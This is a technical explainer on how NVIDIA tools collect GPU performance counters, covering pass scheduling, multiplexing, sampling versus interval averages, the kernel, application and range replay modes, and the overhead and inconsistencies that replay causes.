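# Sampling, Multiplexing and Kernel Replay in GPU Performance Counter Collection

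## How a GPU counts events, and why it cannot count them all at once

A performance counter is a hardware register that counts one kind of event while a processor runs, such as executed instructions or clock cycles in which the memory interface was busy. Programmers read the counters in a graphics processing unit (GPU) to find out why a program is slow, and data center operators read them to see how much of their hardware is in use. A GPU has far more kinds of events worth counting than registers to count them in.

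NVIDIA supplies several tools that read the counters on its GPUs. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing GPU programs, and CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface, is a library that programmers use to build their own measuring tools. Nsight Compute is a profiler that measures individual pieces of GPU work in detail. DCGM, the Data Center GPU Manager, monitors whole GPUs continuously during normal operation. These tools deal with the shortage of registers in different ways, so their numbers mean different things.

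### Kernels, multiprocessors and warps

The CPU gives the GPU work by launching kernels, which are programs that many threads run at once, usually each on its own piece of the data. The GPU spreads these threads over its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), a set of identical processing units. The A100 in an example from *Profiling*, the chapter on counter metrics in NVIDIA's DCGM manual, has 108 SMs.

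Threads on an SM run in groups of 32, called warps. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* for Nsight Compute, each SM has four partitions, each with its own scheduler and execution units. On every cycle, the scheduler looks for a warp that is ready and issues its next instruction. A warp that is waiting for data from memory stays on the SM and still counts as active. An SM can therefore be active for a whole second while computing very little.

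The scheduler sends instructions to pipelines, each of which handles one class of operation. The tensor pipeline executes matrix-multiply instructions, which make up most of the arithmetic in neural networks. Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which this pipeline is active, and it is the obvious metric for measuring neural network computation from the outside.

### From raw counter to metric

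The most detailed public description of the counting circuitry, envytools' *PCOUNTER*, is reverse-engineered and covers older NVIDIA chips. It uses the term "signal" for a single wire that carries a 0 or a 1, which the hardware checks on every clock cycle. One signal might be 1 whenever a certain unit is busy. A counter attached to it adds one for each such cycle, and dividing the total by the number of elapsed cycles gives the percentage of time the unit was busy. Another signal might be 1 in each cycle in which a microcontroller executes an instruction, so the total is the number of instructions executed.

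On the chips that envytools describes, up to 256 signals run into one block of counting hardware, but the block can count only four events at once in one mode and twelve in another. Software chooses which signals reach the counters by writing to selection registers, and it has to change the selection to count anything else. Events on signals that aren't connected to a counter are not recorded. NVIDIA's documentation describes a similar constraint on current GPUs, though the details differ.

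Users of the tools mostly ask for metrics rather than raw counters. NVIDIA's *Usage*, the main chapter of the CUPTI manual, explains that a metric is a value calculated from one or more raw counters. A cache hit rate, for instance, needs two counters because it is the number of hits divided by the number of lookups. Some metrics need many more. A throughput metric, in NVIDIA's terminology, is the highest percentage of peak reached by any counter in a set, so the hardware must collect the whole set before the tool can report the metric.

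There is a second step in the calculation, because every SM has its own copy of the counter. CUPTI offers four ways to combine the copies: the sum, the average, the minimum and the maximum over all identical units. For tensor activity on a GPU with N multiprocessors, the average comes to roughly

tensor activity = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / (N × c),

where aᵢ is the number of cycles in which the tensor pipeline of SM number i was active and c is the number of cycles that elapsed. The formula discards a good deal. A tensor activity of 0.2, in the DCGM manual's own example, could mean that a fifth of the SMs ran at full utilization the whole time, or that all of them ran at a fifth of it, or that all of them ran flat out for a fifth of the interval and then stopped. Asking CUPTI for the minimum and maximum over the SMs would pick out the case in which most of them stood idle. It would not separate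 steady light use from a short burst, since the total on each SM is the same in both.

### Counter domains and the schedule of passes

Each GPU counter belongs to a counter domain, a part of the monitoring hardware that determines how and where the GPU collects the counter. A domain can collect only a limited number of counters at once. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, that number may vary with the counters selected, so users cannot assume a fixed limit. Some GPUs also cannot collect certain counters together. For example, DCGM cannot collect SM activity and tensor activity together on the V100 (2017), but it can on the T4 (2018).

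Other counters are more flexible. For the metric `l1tex__throughput`, which measures how close the first-level cache came to its peak rate, the *Profiling Guide* lists one required domain and two others, of which the tool must use one. If one of those two is full, the other may still have space.

When the GPU cannot collect all the requested counters at once, CUPTI's profiling interface requires the same GPU work to run several times. Each run, called a pass, collects a different subset of the counters. A single metric with many inputs can require many passes.

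CUPTI works out the schedule before any measurement starts. The tool gives CUPTI a list of metrics, and CUPTI breaks each metric down into its raw counters and assigns these to passes. It writes the result into a block of data called the configuration image, which records how many passes the list needs and what each pass collects. In the CUPTI manual's example, three metrics collected together take three passes. Once the tool has collected the data pass by pass, CUPTI calculates the metrics from the stored counts. A tool can reuse a saved image, but only for the same list of metrics on the same type of chip.

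Suppose that domain A can hold 4 counters at once and domain B can hold 2 (these capacities are invented, and real domains are less regular). A user requests 7 counters from A and 3 from B. Domain A needs 7/4 passes, rounded up to 2, and domain B needs 3/2, also rounded up to 2. Both domains count at the same time, so the total is the larger of the two figures, which is 2 passes. In the first pass the hardware collects four counters from A and two from B, and in the second it collects the remaining three from A and one from B. Other requests to this hypothetical chip need the following numbers of passes.

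| Counters from A | Counters from B | Total | Passes for A | Passes for B | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Ten counters can take two, three or five passes, and twelve can take fewer passes than ten. Flexible counters can reduce the number of passes. Nine counters from A and three from B would need three passes, but if B can also collect one of the nine, the scheduler can assign it to B and finish in two. Exclusions can increase the number. If no two of the three B counters can be collected together, the original request takes three passes, even though B has enough slots for them. The rounding rule therefore gives a minimum, and the real schedule may need more passes.

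In the developer forum thread *Methodology for the choice of metrics for Nsight Compute Sections?*, a user asked whether hardware or software explained why profiling went much faster when all the metrics came from one of Nsight Compute's predefined groups. NVIDIA's staff replied that the number of passes generally depends on which metrics the user picks, not how many, and that no good rule of thumb predicts it before the tool schedules the metrics for the actual chip. Some groups are known to fit in one pass. Overlap between metrics can also account for part of the saving. In the timeline mode known as PM sampling, if two metrics in the same pass depend on the same raw counter, the tool collects it only once, so adding a metric may require no extra data collection.

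The toy example omits two complications. Nsight Compute obtains some of its metrics by software patching, which inserts counting instructions into the kernel. These instructions slow the kernel down and would distort the hardware counts, so these metrics get their own passes. Other values, such as the number of threads in a launch, are available without measurement and need no pass.

The number of copies of each unit also complicates counting. NVIDIA's *Performance Counters*, a page about an older profiler, describes a setting that controlled whether the tool read a counter from every unit on the chip or only from as many as fit into one pass. The one-pass option was quicker but left some units unobserved, so a shortage of counting hardware can leave some units unmeasured as well as some periods of time. The profiler reported the percentage of units it had covered.

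A tool that cannot repeat the work can use CUPTI to cap the number of passes. The older version of the interface has a parameter for this, discussed in the forum thread *Purpose of setting maxPassCount in NVPW_RawMetricsConfig_BeginPassGroup_Params*. If the parameter is set to 1 and the metrics do not fit in one pass, creating the configuration image fails with an error. The default, zero, sets no cap.

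### Interval averages and point samples

How a tool reads the counters matters as much as which counters are running, especially when someone wants to use the readings as a meter.

A tool can count the events in an interval by reading an accumulating counter at the start, C₁, and again at the end, C₂. The difference C₂ − C₁ includes every event between the two readings, however long the interval and however unevenly the events occurred. Dividing it by the number of elapsed cycles gives the average number of events per cycle over the interval. Both results are valid only if the counter ran without interruption, nobody reset it or switched it to another signal, and it did not overflow unnoticed. Narrow registers can overflow quickly. For example, a 32-bit counter that adds one on every cycle of a 1 GHz clock returns to zero after about 4.3 seconds.

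A point sample records the GPU's state at one instant. Nsight Compute's warp sampling takes point samples at a fixed interval, which ranges from 32 cycles on small GPUs to perhaps 2,048 on large ones. Each time, a sampler in each SM picks one active warp at random and records which instruction it has reached and whether it is stalled. The sampler does not record what the warps do between samples.

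Short bursts of work show the difference between an accumulating counter and point sampling. Suppose a GPU is busy for 10 milliseconds of every second, or 1% of the time. A tool that reads an accumulating counter once a second gets 1% every time, wherever in the second the burst falls. A tool that takes one point sample a second records only "busy" or "idle". If the samples fall at random relative to the bursts, the share of "busy" samples approaches 1% in the long run, with a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points after an hour (3,600 samples). But if the bursts and samples both repeat exactly once a second, the tool may hit every burst or miss every one, and measuring for longer does not help. Point sampling is therefore reliable only when the timing of the work is unrelated to the timing of the samples. Someone who wants to hide work has a reason to schedule it between samples,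 but this does not hide it from a counter that runs continuously.

Interval averages don't show how activity varied within the interval, so the 10-millisecond burst looks the same as a full second at 1% utilization.

Tool makers confusingly use the word "sampling" for both methods. PM sampling reads the GPU's performance monitors at short fixed intervals, but each "sample" has a start time and an end time, and its values are percentages of the cycles in between, so they are averages over very short intervals. GPM (GPU Performance Monitoring), a feature of NVIDIA's management library NVML for Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and newer ones, also reports interval averages. NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* documents a call that calculates metrics from two "samples", and *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying values as continuously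 integrated counters, which therefore include any spike in load between the two readings.

Wassermann and colleagues also have some evidence that this matters in practice. They monitored 52 cluster nodes with four H100s each at RWTH Aachen University for four weeks, taking one reading a minute, and compared two measures of GPU utilization with the GPUs' power draw. The counter-based figure from GPM correlated with power at r = 0.86, while the sample-based figure from `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's standard command-line monitor, correlated at r = 0.79. Sampling may not explain the whole gap, because `nvidia-smi` also rounds utilization to whole percentages. Still, one would expect the counter-based figure to correlate better, and the power figures themselves came from an accumulating energy counter.

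### Replay, multiplexing or a single pass

NVIDIA's tools use three methods to work around the shortage of counters. Nsight Compute and CUPTI's range profiling, which measures a marked stretch of a program, use replay. They run the same work once for each pass, and in its usual mode Nsight Compute saves the GPU's memory and restores it between passes. Replay can collect as many metrics as the user is willing to wait for, but the work has to be repeatable.

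DCGM monitors jobs that it cannot rerun. When an operator requests metrics that the hardware cannot collect at the same time, DCGM uses multiplexing, which switches the hardware between groups of counters while the job runs once. Each counter misses the events that occur while another group is active, so even an accumulating counter does not cover the whole interval.

The remaining option is to collect only metrics that fit into a single pass. CUPTI's PM sampling requires this and returns an error for any configuration image that needs more than one pass. DCGM has moved in the same direction. According to the *Profiling* page of NVIDIA's DCGM programming reference, groups of metrics conflict only on GPUs of the Ampere generation (the A100's) and older. On Hopper and newer GPUs, DCGM takes its values from GPM, which captures all of its metrics together. An operator of H100s can therefore monitor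 tensor activity alongside every other GPM metric without multiplexing, but still needs a profiler for metrics that GPM doesn't include.

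## Replaying a kernel to collect more counters

Every pass has to start from the same data, but many kernels overwrite their own input. If a kernel sorts a list in place, a second run starts with a sorted list, takes different branches, and produces counts that can't be combined with those from the first run. By default, Nsight Compute avoids this with kernel replay, which repeats one kernel and restores the GPU's memory between passes.

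### Kernel replay, step by step

Nsight Compute starts the user's program itself and inserts measurement libraries into the new process. These libraries intercept the program's calls to the CUDA driver, the software that passes work to the GPU. According to NVIDIA's guide to the tool, kernel replay then works like this:

1. The program launches a kernel, and the libraries intercept the launch.
2. The tool groups the requested metrics into passes and saves all the GPU memory that the kernel can access.
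3. The kernel runs for the first time while the hardware collects the first group of counters.
4. The tool finds out which part of the memory the kernel has written.
5. It restores that part to its original contents and runs the kernel again with the next group of counters. It repeats this step until it has completed every pass.
6. It merges the counts from all the passes into one set of results for the kernel.

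The first save covers more memory than the later restores because the tool cannot determine in advance which addresses the kernel will write. The tool does not restore memory after the final pass, so memory holds the output of one complete run and the program continues as though the kernel had run once.

The tool saves the copy in the fastest storage that has room for it. It keeps copies of data from the GPU's own memory (device memory) there if enough space is free, and otherwise sends them over a slower connection to the CPU's memory (host memory). If the kernel uses data already in host memory, the tool first tries to keep the copy there too. Device memory often has little free space during neural network training, because the model and its intermediate results can take up most of it.

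If all the requested metrics fit into one pass, Nsight Compute skips saving and restoring memory because the kernel runs only once.

Even a simple kernel can take many passes. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute Command Line Interface*, a manual for a 2021 version, the tool makes 46 passes over a kernel that adds two vectors. As NVIDIA's staff explained in *Methodology for the choice of metrics for Nsight Compute Sections?*, Nsight Compute also makes passes beyond those the counters require, to find good settings for PM sampling and warp sampling, unless the user sets all the sampling parameters by hand.

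Saving memory for replay can also fail. In the forum thread *Unknown error when attempting to profile kernel with Cuda/OpenGL interop*, a user could not profile a kernel that only printed a greeting. The program shared a buffer with the graphics interface OpenGL, and it ran normally without the profiler. The person who replied traced the error to this step.

### Kernels that wait for the CPU or for each other

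Kernel replay works only if everything the kernel needs is in memory when it starts. Some kernels communicate with the CPU while they run. Suppose a kernel writes a request into memory that both processors can access, then loops until the CPU replies. In the first pass, the CPU replies and the kernel finishes. The profiler then restores the memory and runs the kernel again, but the program on the CPU launched the kernel only once and has already answered the one request it expected. The kernel repeats its request, no reply comes, and the program typically hangs.

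Kernels that wait for other kernels have a related problem. When CUPTI measures each kernel separately, it runs them one at a time, and NVIDIA warns that the program can hang if two launches depend on each other. Training on many GPUs relies on such kernels. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, runs communication kernels that must be active on several GPUs at once. If a profiler repeats one of them after the matching kernels on the other GPUs have finished, the exchange cannot complete.

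Nsight Compute added a way around this in 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Updates in 2026.1.1*, the tool can profile such kernels across several processes if they belong to the same process tree, meaning they descend from a common parent. Version 2026.4 extends the option to application replay, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

### Repeating the whole program or a marked stretch

Application replay, introduced in NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute 2020.2*, runs the entire program once for each pass. The program recreates its data every time, so the tool doesn't need to save anything. The CPU code also runs each time, so kernels that wait for the CPU still work normally. But application replay also repeats all the CPU's work, including slow steps such as loading files.

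The program must launch the same kernels in every run and assign them to the same GPUs and streams (queues of GPU work). By default, Nsight Compute matches launches across runs by kernel name and launch size, and by execution order when several launches match on both. If a program launches a kernel four times in one run and five times in the next, the tool may combine counts from launches that did different work.

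Hepkema, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar matching problem in *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall*. They ran database queries under several profilers and combined the records, checking that the number, order and names of the kernels agreed. The kernels didn't match for four combinations of query, data size and GPU. These were all small cases, accounting for 10 milliseconds of the 7.9 seconds of total execution time. A training job has more sources of variation than a fixed database query, so its random seeds and data order, for example, would have to be the same in every run.

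Range replay, which NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Profiling with the Latest Nsight Compute* introduced with version 2022.1, repeats a marked stretch of the program. The user marks the start and end in the code, and the tool records every CUDA call and kernel launch between them, from any CPU thread. It then replays the recorded sequence once per pass, saving and restoring device and host memory as necessary. Kernels inside the range can run at the same time, as they do in normal operation, but the tool reports only one set of metrics for the whole range, so the user cannot tell what each kernel contributed.

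To record and replay the calls, the tool must be able to synchronize all active CUDA contexts (a context holds a program's state on a GPU) at the start of the range. It does not support some CUDA features inside a range, including CUDA graphs (prerecorded sets of kernels with their dependencies), virtual memory management and the stream-ordered memory allocator. One unsupported call makes the whole range impossible to profile. The program should also keep any host memory allocated if the GPU writes to it during the range, because the tool tries to restore that memory afterwards. If the program has freed the memory and reused the address, the result is unpredictable.

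In principle, a range could cover an entire program. In *Get the total L2 Cache data volume during the complete execution*, a user wanted to measure a program's total cache traffic. The reply was that Nsight Compute doesn't directly support this, but that range replay might work in theory if the program was small enough for the tool to store all its state changes.

Application range replay avoids both the recording and the storage by running the whole program again for each pass and measuring a marked range. Kernels in the range can overlap, and the program can use CUDA calls that range replay doesn't support. The program has to be repeatable, as in ordinary application replay.

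In kernel replay, Nsight Compute can also repeat a whole CUDA graph as a single piece of work, which helps when some of the graph's kernels must run concurrently. Some metrics, such as those for individual instructions, are not available in this mode.

### User replay and checkpoints in CUPTI

CUPTI also offers kernel replay and application replay. NVIDIA recommends application replay for devices with little memory, since the tool keeps partial results in a file between runs and doesn't need to copy the GPU's data. In the third mode, user replay, the developer of the measuring tool writes the loop. The developer's code marks the start of a pass, launches the work, marks the end, and repeats these steps until CUPTI reports that all passes are complete. If the developer also marks the ranges by hand, one range can contain many kernels that run concurrently.

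In user replay, the developer must restore the data. Since CUDA 11.5, CUPTI has included a checkpoint library for this. The developer's code saves a checkpoint before the first pass and restores it before each later one. CUPTI stores the saved data in device memory first, then in host memory, and finally in files on disk. The developer can reserve memory for the program, but NVIDIA's *CUpti_Checkpoint* warns that saving and restoring become slower when the data goes to host memory, and possibly much slower when it goes to disk. If there is not enough room anywhere, the save fails with an out-of-memory error.

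A restore normally copies back all the device memory that existed at the time of the save. NVIDIA's *CUPTI Checkpoint API* has an option to restore only the blocks that have changed. CUPTI reuses its record of the changed blocks for later restores, so the program must always restore at the same point in its execution, or the result may be wrong.

NVIDIA has confirmed that a program can safely launch kernels and copy memory between saving and restoring a checkpoint. Other CUDA calls, such as allocating or freeing device memory, may work or may leave the data only partly restored, and the library cannot always detect the error. Restoring a checkpoint also leaves the caches and the ordinary state of the CPU program unchanged, so a loop counter on the CPU, for example, would keep its new value.

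| Mode | What runs again | Who restores the data | Can kernels overlap? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel replay | One kernel | The profiler | No | The kernel must not need the CPU or other kernels while it runs |
| Application replay | The whole program | The program, by starting again | No in Nsight Compute; yes in CUPTI with hand-marked ranges | Every run launches the same work |
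| Range replay | The recorded CUDA calls and kernels in a range | The profiler | Yes | The range contains only supported CUDA calls |
| Application range replay | The whole program, measured in a range | The program, by starting again | Yes | Every run launches the same work |
| CUPTI user replay | Whatever the developer puts in the loop | The developer, usually with a checkpoint | Yes, with hand-marked ranges | The checkpoint covers all the state that changes |

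### A cost model for kernel replay

A simple formula shows where the time goes. Let A be the amount of memory that the kernel can access, W the amount that it writes, b the speed at which the tool copies data, P the number of passes and t the normal running time of the kernel. For two or more passes, the total time is

total time = A/b + P·t + (P − 1)·W/b.

The first term is the time for the initial save, the second is the time the GPU spends running the kernel, and the third is the time for the restores, which number one fewer than the passes. With a single pass the tool saves nothing, so the total is t.

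An illustrative kernel runs for 1 ms, can access 20 GB of memory, writes 2 GB of it and needs 30 passes to collect the metrics. If the tool keeps the saved copies in device memory and moves data at 1 TB/s, the save takes 20 ms, the 30 runs take 30 ms and the 29 restores of 2 GB take 58 ms, for a total of 108 ms. If the copies have to go to host memory at 50 GB/s, the total is 1,590 ms. The last two rows of the table show the same kernel with a checkpoint that restores all 20 GB every time.

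| Copy speed | Memory restored per pass | Save | Kernel runs | Restores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB/s | 2 GB | 20 ms | 30 ms | 58 ms | 108 ms |
| 50 GB/s | 2 GB | 400 ms | 30 ms | 1,160 ms | 1,590 ms |
| 1 TB/s | 20 GB | 20 ms | 30 ms | 580 ms | 630 ms |
| 50 GB/s | 20 GB | 400 ms | 30 ms | 11,600 ms | 12,030 ms |

Each additional pass takes 3 ms in the first case and 41 ms in the second, of which the kernel itself takes only 1 ms. A user who is short of device memory can therefore save a lot of time by requesting fewer metrics.

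Under this model, short kernels also have the highest overhead relative to their run time. If a kernel runs for 10 microseconds in a program with 20 GB of accessible data, the initial save takes 20 ms at 1 TB/s, which is 2,000 times as long as the kernel, and restores add more time. A program that launches thousands of such kernels incurs this overhead at every launch the user profiles.

Application replay takes roughly P times the program's running time. For a 10-minute program and 30 passes, that is 5 hours whether the user profiles one kernel or all of them, unless the user stops each run early. With kernel replay, profiling 10,000 launches of the example kernel would take 18 minutes at the higher copy speed and about 4.4 hours at the lower one, while profiling a single launch would take at most a couple of seconds.

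The formula leaves out several sources of overhead. Nsight Compute takes a relatively long time to set up the first kernel it profiles in each context, although it can reuse the configuration as long as the list of metrics stays the same. By default it also resets the caches between passes, which takes longer on chips with larger caches. Finding the memory that the kernel has written also takes time. If the tool compared the memory with the saved copy, it would have to read both, which could take about as long as the initial save. The formula also uses the kernel's normal running time for every pass, but passes can take longer. Nsight Compute can fix the GPU's clock speed to keep the passes alike, which may make each pass slower than a normal run, and software patching slows the passes that use it.

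### Measured slowdowns

Two recent studies measured how much replay slows down real programs. Hepkema and colleagues ran TPC-H, a standard set of database queries, with cuDF, an open-source GPU library for database operations. They used an L4, a small data center GPU, and a GH200, which combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU. With Nsight Compute's default settings and a large set of metrics, the queries took 3,057 times as long as normal on the L4 and 4,989 times as long on the GH200.

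*Swift and Trustworthy Large-Scale GPU Simulation with Fine-Grained Error Modeling* (Chung, Na and colleagues, 2025) compares the overhead of different profiling methods for selecting representative kernels for a hardware simulator. Collecting only 12 metrics with Nsight Compute slowed the general-purpose programs in the Rodinia benchmark by a factor of about 36 and the machine learning programs in the CASIO benchmark by a factor of 3,704.

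Both groups also tried Nsight Systems, an NVIDIA profiler that records when each kernel starts and ends but does not collect counters for each kernel.

| Workload | Nsight Compute, larger metric set | Nsight Compute, single pass | Nsight Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H on an L4 (Hepkema and colleagues) | 3,057× | 7.57× | 1.04× |
| TPC-H on a GH200 (Hepkema and colleagues) | 4,989× | 126× | 1.14× |
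| Rodinia (Chung and colleagues) | 35.57×, with 12 metrics | – | 1.54× |
| CASIO (Chung and colleagues) | 3,704×, with 12 metrics | – | 5.53× |

The hundredfold gap between Rodinia and CASIO shows that the number of metrics is a poor guide to the slowdown. Chung and colleagues plotted the running times of six CASIO kernels, which ranged from about 1.5 to 80 microseconds. Machine learning programs launch huge numbers of kernels like these. GPT-2, in the study's largest set of workloads, launches more than 50 million. For programs made of such short kernels, a slowdown in the thousands is about what the overhead model would predict.

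The workloads in the largest set were models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and each ran for about half an hour. Chung and colleagues did not profile these with Nsight Compute, but estimated from the overhead on CASIO that earlier methods of selecting kernels would need up to 78.68 days of profiling and processing for a single workload.

Nsight Compute doesn't save or restore memory when there is only one pass, so the single-pass results need a different explanation. Hepkema and colleagues chose a small set of metrics that fit into one pass and turned off the tool's clock control. Kernel times were within 4% of those Nsight Systems recorded, but the queries as a whole took 7.57 times as long on the L4 and 126 times as long on the GH200. The extra time must therefore have gone into work around the kernels, such as intercepting each launch and reading out the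 counters.

A fixed overhead per kernel causes a larger relative slowdown on a faster GPU, but this explains only part of the difference between the two machines. The kernels ran at most 5.2 times as fast on the GH200. If each kernel had taken the same extra time on both machines, and the complete queries had sped up by as much as the kernels, the slowdown on the GH200 would have been about 35 times. The overhead per kernel was probably also higher on the GH200 system.

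Going from a single pass to the full set of metrics multiplied the running time by about 400 on the L4 and by about 40 on the GH200. Slower copying on the L4 may partly explain the difference. The L4's memory bandwidth is 300 GB/s, compared with 4,022 GB/s on the GH200. A copy within device memory reads and writes every byte, so it can run at no more than half the bandwidth. The L4 also has only 22 GiB of memory, so a program that uses more than half of it leaves no room for a complete second copy.

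### The cost of software-patched metrics

Hardware counters add very little to a kernel's running time. Software patching adds much more, because the GPU has to execute extra code for every patched instruction. This overhead therefore grows with the number of instructions as well as the number of passes. The slowdown doesn't make the results wrong, because these metrics count how often something happens rather than how long it takes.

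CUPTI can also patch kernels, and it gives the developer some control over the overhead. By default it patches every kernel in a module (a package of compiled GPU code), including kernels the program may never launch during the measurement. With lazy patching enabled, it patches a kernel only when the program first launches it. This suits programs that use only a few of the many kernels in a module.

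Chung and colleagues measured the slowdown from this technique using NVBit, a separate NVIDIA tool that also inserts instructions into compiled kernels. Counting instructions with NVBit slowed Rodinia by a factor of 94 and CASIO by a factor of 294. Nsight Compute slowed Rodinia less, by a factor of 36, but slowed CASIO far more, by a factor of 3,704. This pattern makes sense if replay adds the most overhead when a program launches many short kernels, while inserted instructions add the most when each kernel does a lot of work.

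In the model, a patched pass takes longer than t. Suppose the example kernel needs one additional pass for patched metrics and takes 50 times as long to run in that pass (an invented figure). At 1 TB/s, the pass adds 50 ms for the kernel and 2 ms for the restore, which raises the total from 108 ms to 160 ms. The patched pass would take slightly more than 17 times as long as an ordinary one.

### Why replay stays in the laboratory

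An operator could not leave replay on in a production training job. If the job slowed down as much as the CASIO programs did, a one-second training step would take more than an hour. GPUs that train a model together usually exchange results at every step, so profiling one would delay all the others. The copies would also use device memory, leaving less for the model. Application replay needs no copies, but a month-long training run that required 30 passes would take 30 months. Every run would also have to launch the same kernels in the same order.

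Collecting only the metrics that fit in a single pass avoids replaying the kernel, but the TPC-H measurements suggest that Nsight Compute would still add too much overhead to each kernel for continuous use. Engineers can profile a few selected kernels in a live job if they accept a pause, but the results would cover only those launches.

None of this matters much in a laboratory, where the program can be short and the GPU has nothing else to do. An engineer can take one training step with a known model, replay its kernels, and count the matrix-multiply instructions in detail. The engineer can then run the same step repeatedly under an always-on collector to measure its tensor activity. The operator can use the ratio of tensor activity to instruction count to interpret production readings. The ratio depends on the kernels, the number format and the type of GPU, so the engineer has to repeat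 the calibration when any of them changes.

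## Why replayed passes can disagree

Nsight Compute restores a kernel's memory before each replay, but the combined results are correct only if the kernel also does the same work in the same way on every pass. The kernel may behave differently because the tool cannot restore everything that affects it, such as the contents of the caches, and because other activity on the GPU changes from pass to pass.

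The counters appear to be accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, found a way to read each SM's counters before NVIDIA's software combines them. They ran a test kernel that kept some SMs busy longer than others and used its own clock readings to record the active cycles. The counters matched these records to within 0.2%, so when two passes give very different counts, the GPU probably behaved differently in each.

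### Ratios from two passes

Suppose a tool counts 900 cache hits in one pass and 850 queries (lookups) in another, and so reports a hit rate of 900/850, or 106%. Both counts can be correct if the kernel made 1,000 queries in the first pass and 850 in the second, with a true hit rate of 90% both times. If the tool had counted the queries in the first pass and the hits in the second, it would have reported 765/1,000, or 76.5%, which is also wrong but looks plausible.

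Let h be the true hit rate in the pass that counts hits, Q₁ the number of queries in that pass, and Q₂ the number in the pass that counts queries. Then

reported hit rate = h × Q₁/Q₂.

The result exceeds 100% only if Q₁/Q₂ is greater than 1/h. If the true hit rate h is 95%, the first pass needs just over 5% more queries than the second. If h is 50%, it needs more than twice as many. Impossible values therefore reveal errors mainly in metrics that are close to their maximum.

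This problem often affects the hit rate of the L2 cache, which all the SMs share. In the forum thread *L2 hit rate more than 100%*, NVIDIA's staff explained that some GPUs can collect both of the counters for the hit rate in one pass, but that the user's GPU needed two. A user in *Weird Number for L2 Cache Hitrate* got an L2 hit rate of 179.27%, and 2,418.75% for one type of read.

Throughput metrics can also go out of range. *Memory throughput in ncu* discusses a reading of 106.01% of peak throughput, which the reply said could be due to multiple passes. Such a reading does not prove that passes disagreed, because NVIDIA defines the peak as the highest rate the hardware can sustain indefinitely for typical operations, and a kernel can occasionally exceed it.

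Nsight Compute deliberately leaves impossible values uncorrected, which NVIDIA says keeps the rest of the report consistent. If the tool lowered a 106% hit rate to 100%, the rate would no longer match the hits and queries listed elsewhere, and the user would lose a clear warning.

Even a small disagreement can matter when someone subtracts one count from another. In *Question about cache metrics*, a user with an RTX 3080 listed 38,264,032 L2 hits and 2,098,020 misses, a total of 40,362,052. The counter for total accesses gave 40,214,300. The reply said the most likely cause was that the counts were collected in separate passes. The totals differ by 0.4%, but subtracting the hits from the counted total gives 1,950,268 misses, 7% fewer than the miss counter recorded.

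### What changes from one pass to the next

Caches are one source of disagreement. Suppose a kernel reads 20 MB of data once on a GPU with a 40 MB L2 cache. In the first pass, the cache may hold only data from earlier kernels, so every read goes to device memory. In the second pass, much of the 20 MB may still be in the cache from the first. The kernel then gets more hits and finishes sooner, although its input and instructions are the same.

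The clock speed can also change. A GPU that has been idle usually runs at a lower clock speed, so later passes may run faster than the first. Temperature and power draw also affect the clock. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (Chu and Li, 2026) puts the typical variation at 5–15% between measurements made minutes or hours apart. Runs in application replay can be that far apart. The clock doesn't change how many instructions a simple kernel executes, but it changes cycle counts. If a read from memory takes 500 nanoseconds, a warp waits 500 cycles for it at 1 GHz and 550 cycles at 1.1 GHz.

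The GPU may also distribute the work differently between passes. It divides a kernel's threads into thread blocks and assigns each block to an SM. When one block finishes, another takes its place, so small differences in timing affect which SM gets which block. Each SM has its own first-level (L1) cache, so a different assignment changes which blocks share a cache, even if the total number of instructions stays the same.

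Work is often divided unevenly among SMs. Wang and colleagues profiled a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, on an H20 with 78 SMs. The kernel had 128 pieces of work, so 50 SMs processed two pieces each and 28 processed one. The SMs with two pieces executed about twice as many instructions as those with one. If a different 50 SMs got the extra work in another pass, this would distort a comparison of individual SMs across passes, but not a total over all the SMs.

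The location of the active SMs also affects how requests are spread across the L2 cache. On an H100, whose L2 cache has two partitions, Wang and colleagues restricted a kernel to 40 SMs, with 8 in one partition and 32 in the other. Half of the cache's 80 slices received 3.98 times as many requests as the other half. A kernel too small to fill the GPU could therefore distribute its L2 requests very differently from one pass to the next if it ran on different SMs each time.

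Some kernels do a variable amount of work by design. In a spin loop, a thread repeatedly reads a value in memory until another thread changes it. If the thread checks every 100 cycles, a wait of 10,000 cycles takes 100 reads and a wait of 12,000 cycles takes 120. So the number of instructions and cache queries depends on timing, even if the final result is always the same.

Other parts of the GPU can add traffic. Copy engines, which move data without using the SMs, share the L2 cache and device memory with the kernel, as do the display and video hardware. They also share PCIe, the link to the CPU, and NVLink, the link to other GPUs. Nsight Compute cannot separate the SMs' device memory traffic from the rest. An extra megabyte of copying barely changes the count for a kernel that moves a gigabyte, but doubles it for a kernel that moves one megabyte.

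Other processes can have a much larger effect. In *Abnormal values of nsight compute*, a user profiled a process with a 40% limit under MPS, an NVIDIA service that lets several processes share a GPU. The user then profiled it again while another process ran in the background with a 60% limit. Nsight Compute reported higher memory bandwidth for the first process in the second run, although competition should have reduced it. The user suspected that the tool was measuring the whole GPU, which fits the warning in NVIDIA's guide that the tool generally cannot isolate one process under MPS.

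### Short kernels

Errors from multiple passes are worst when a kernel is too short or too small to reach a steady state, which NVIDIA says generally takes more than 20 microseconds. The steady state is presumably when the GPU has enough work to keep all its SMs occupied. Before that, the caches are filling and blocks are still starting. At the end, some SMs run out of work before others. These phases take up a small part of a long kernel's runtime, but may take up nearly all of a short kernel's.

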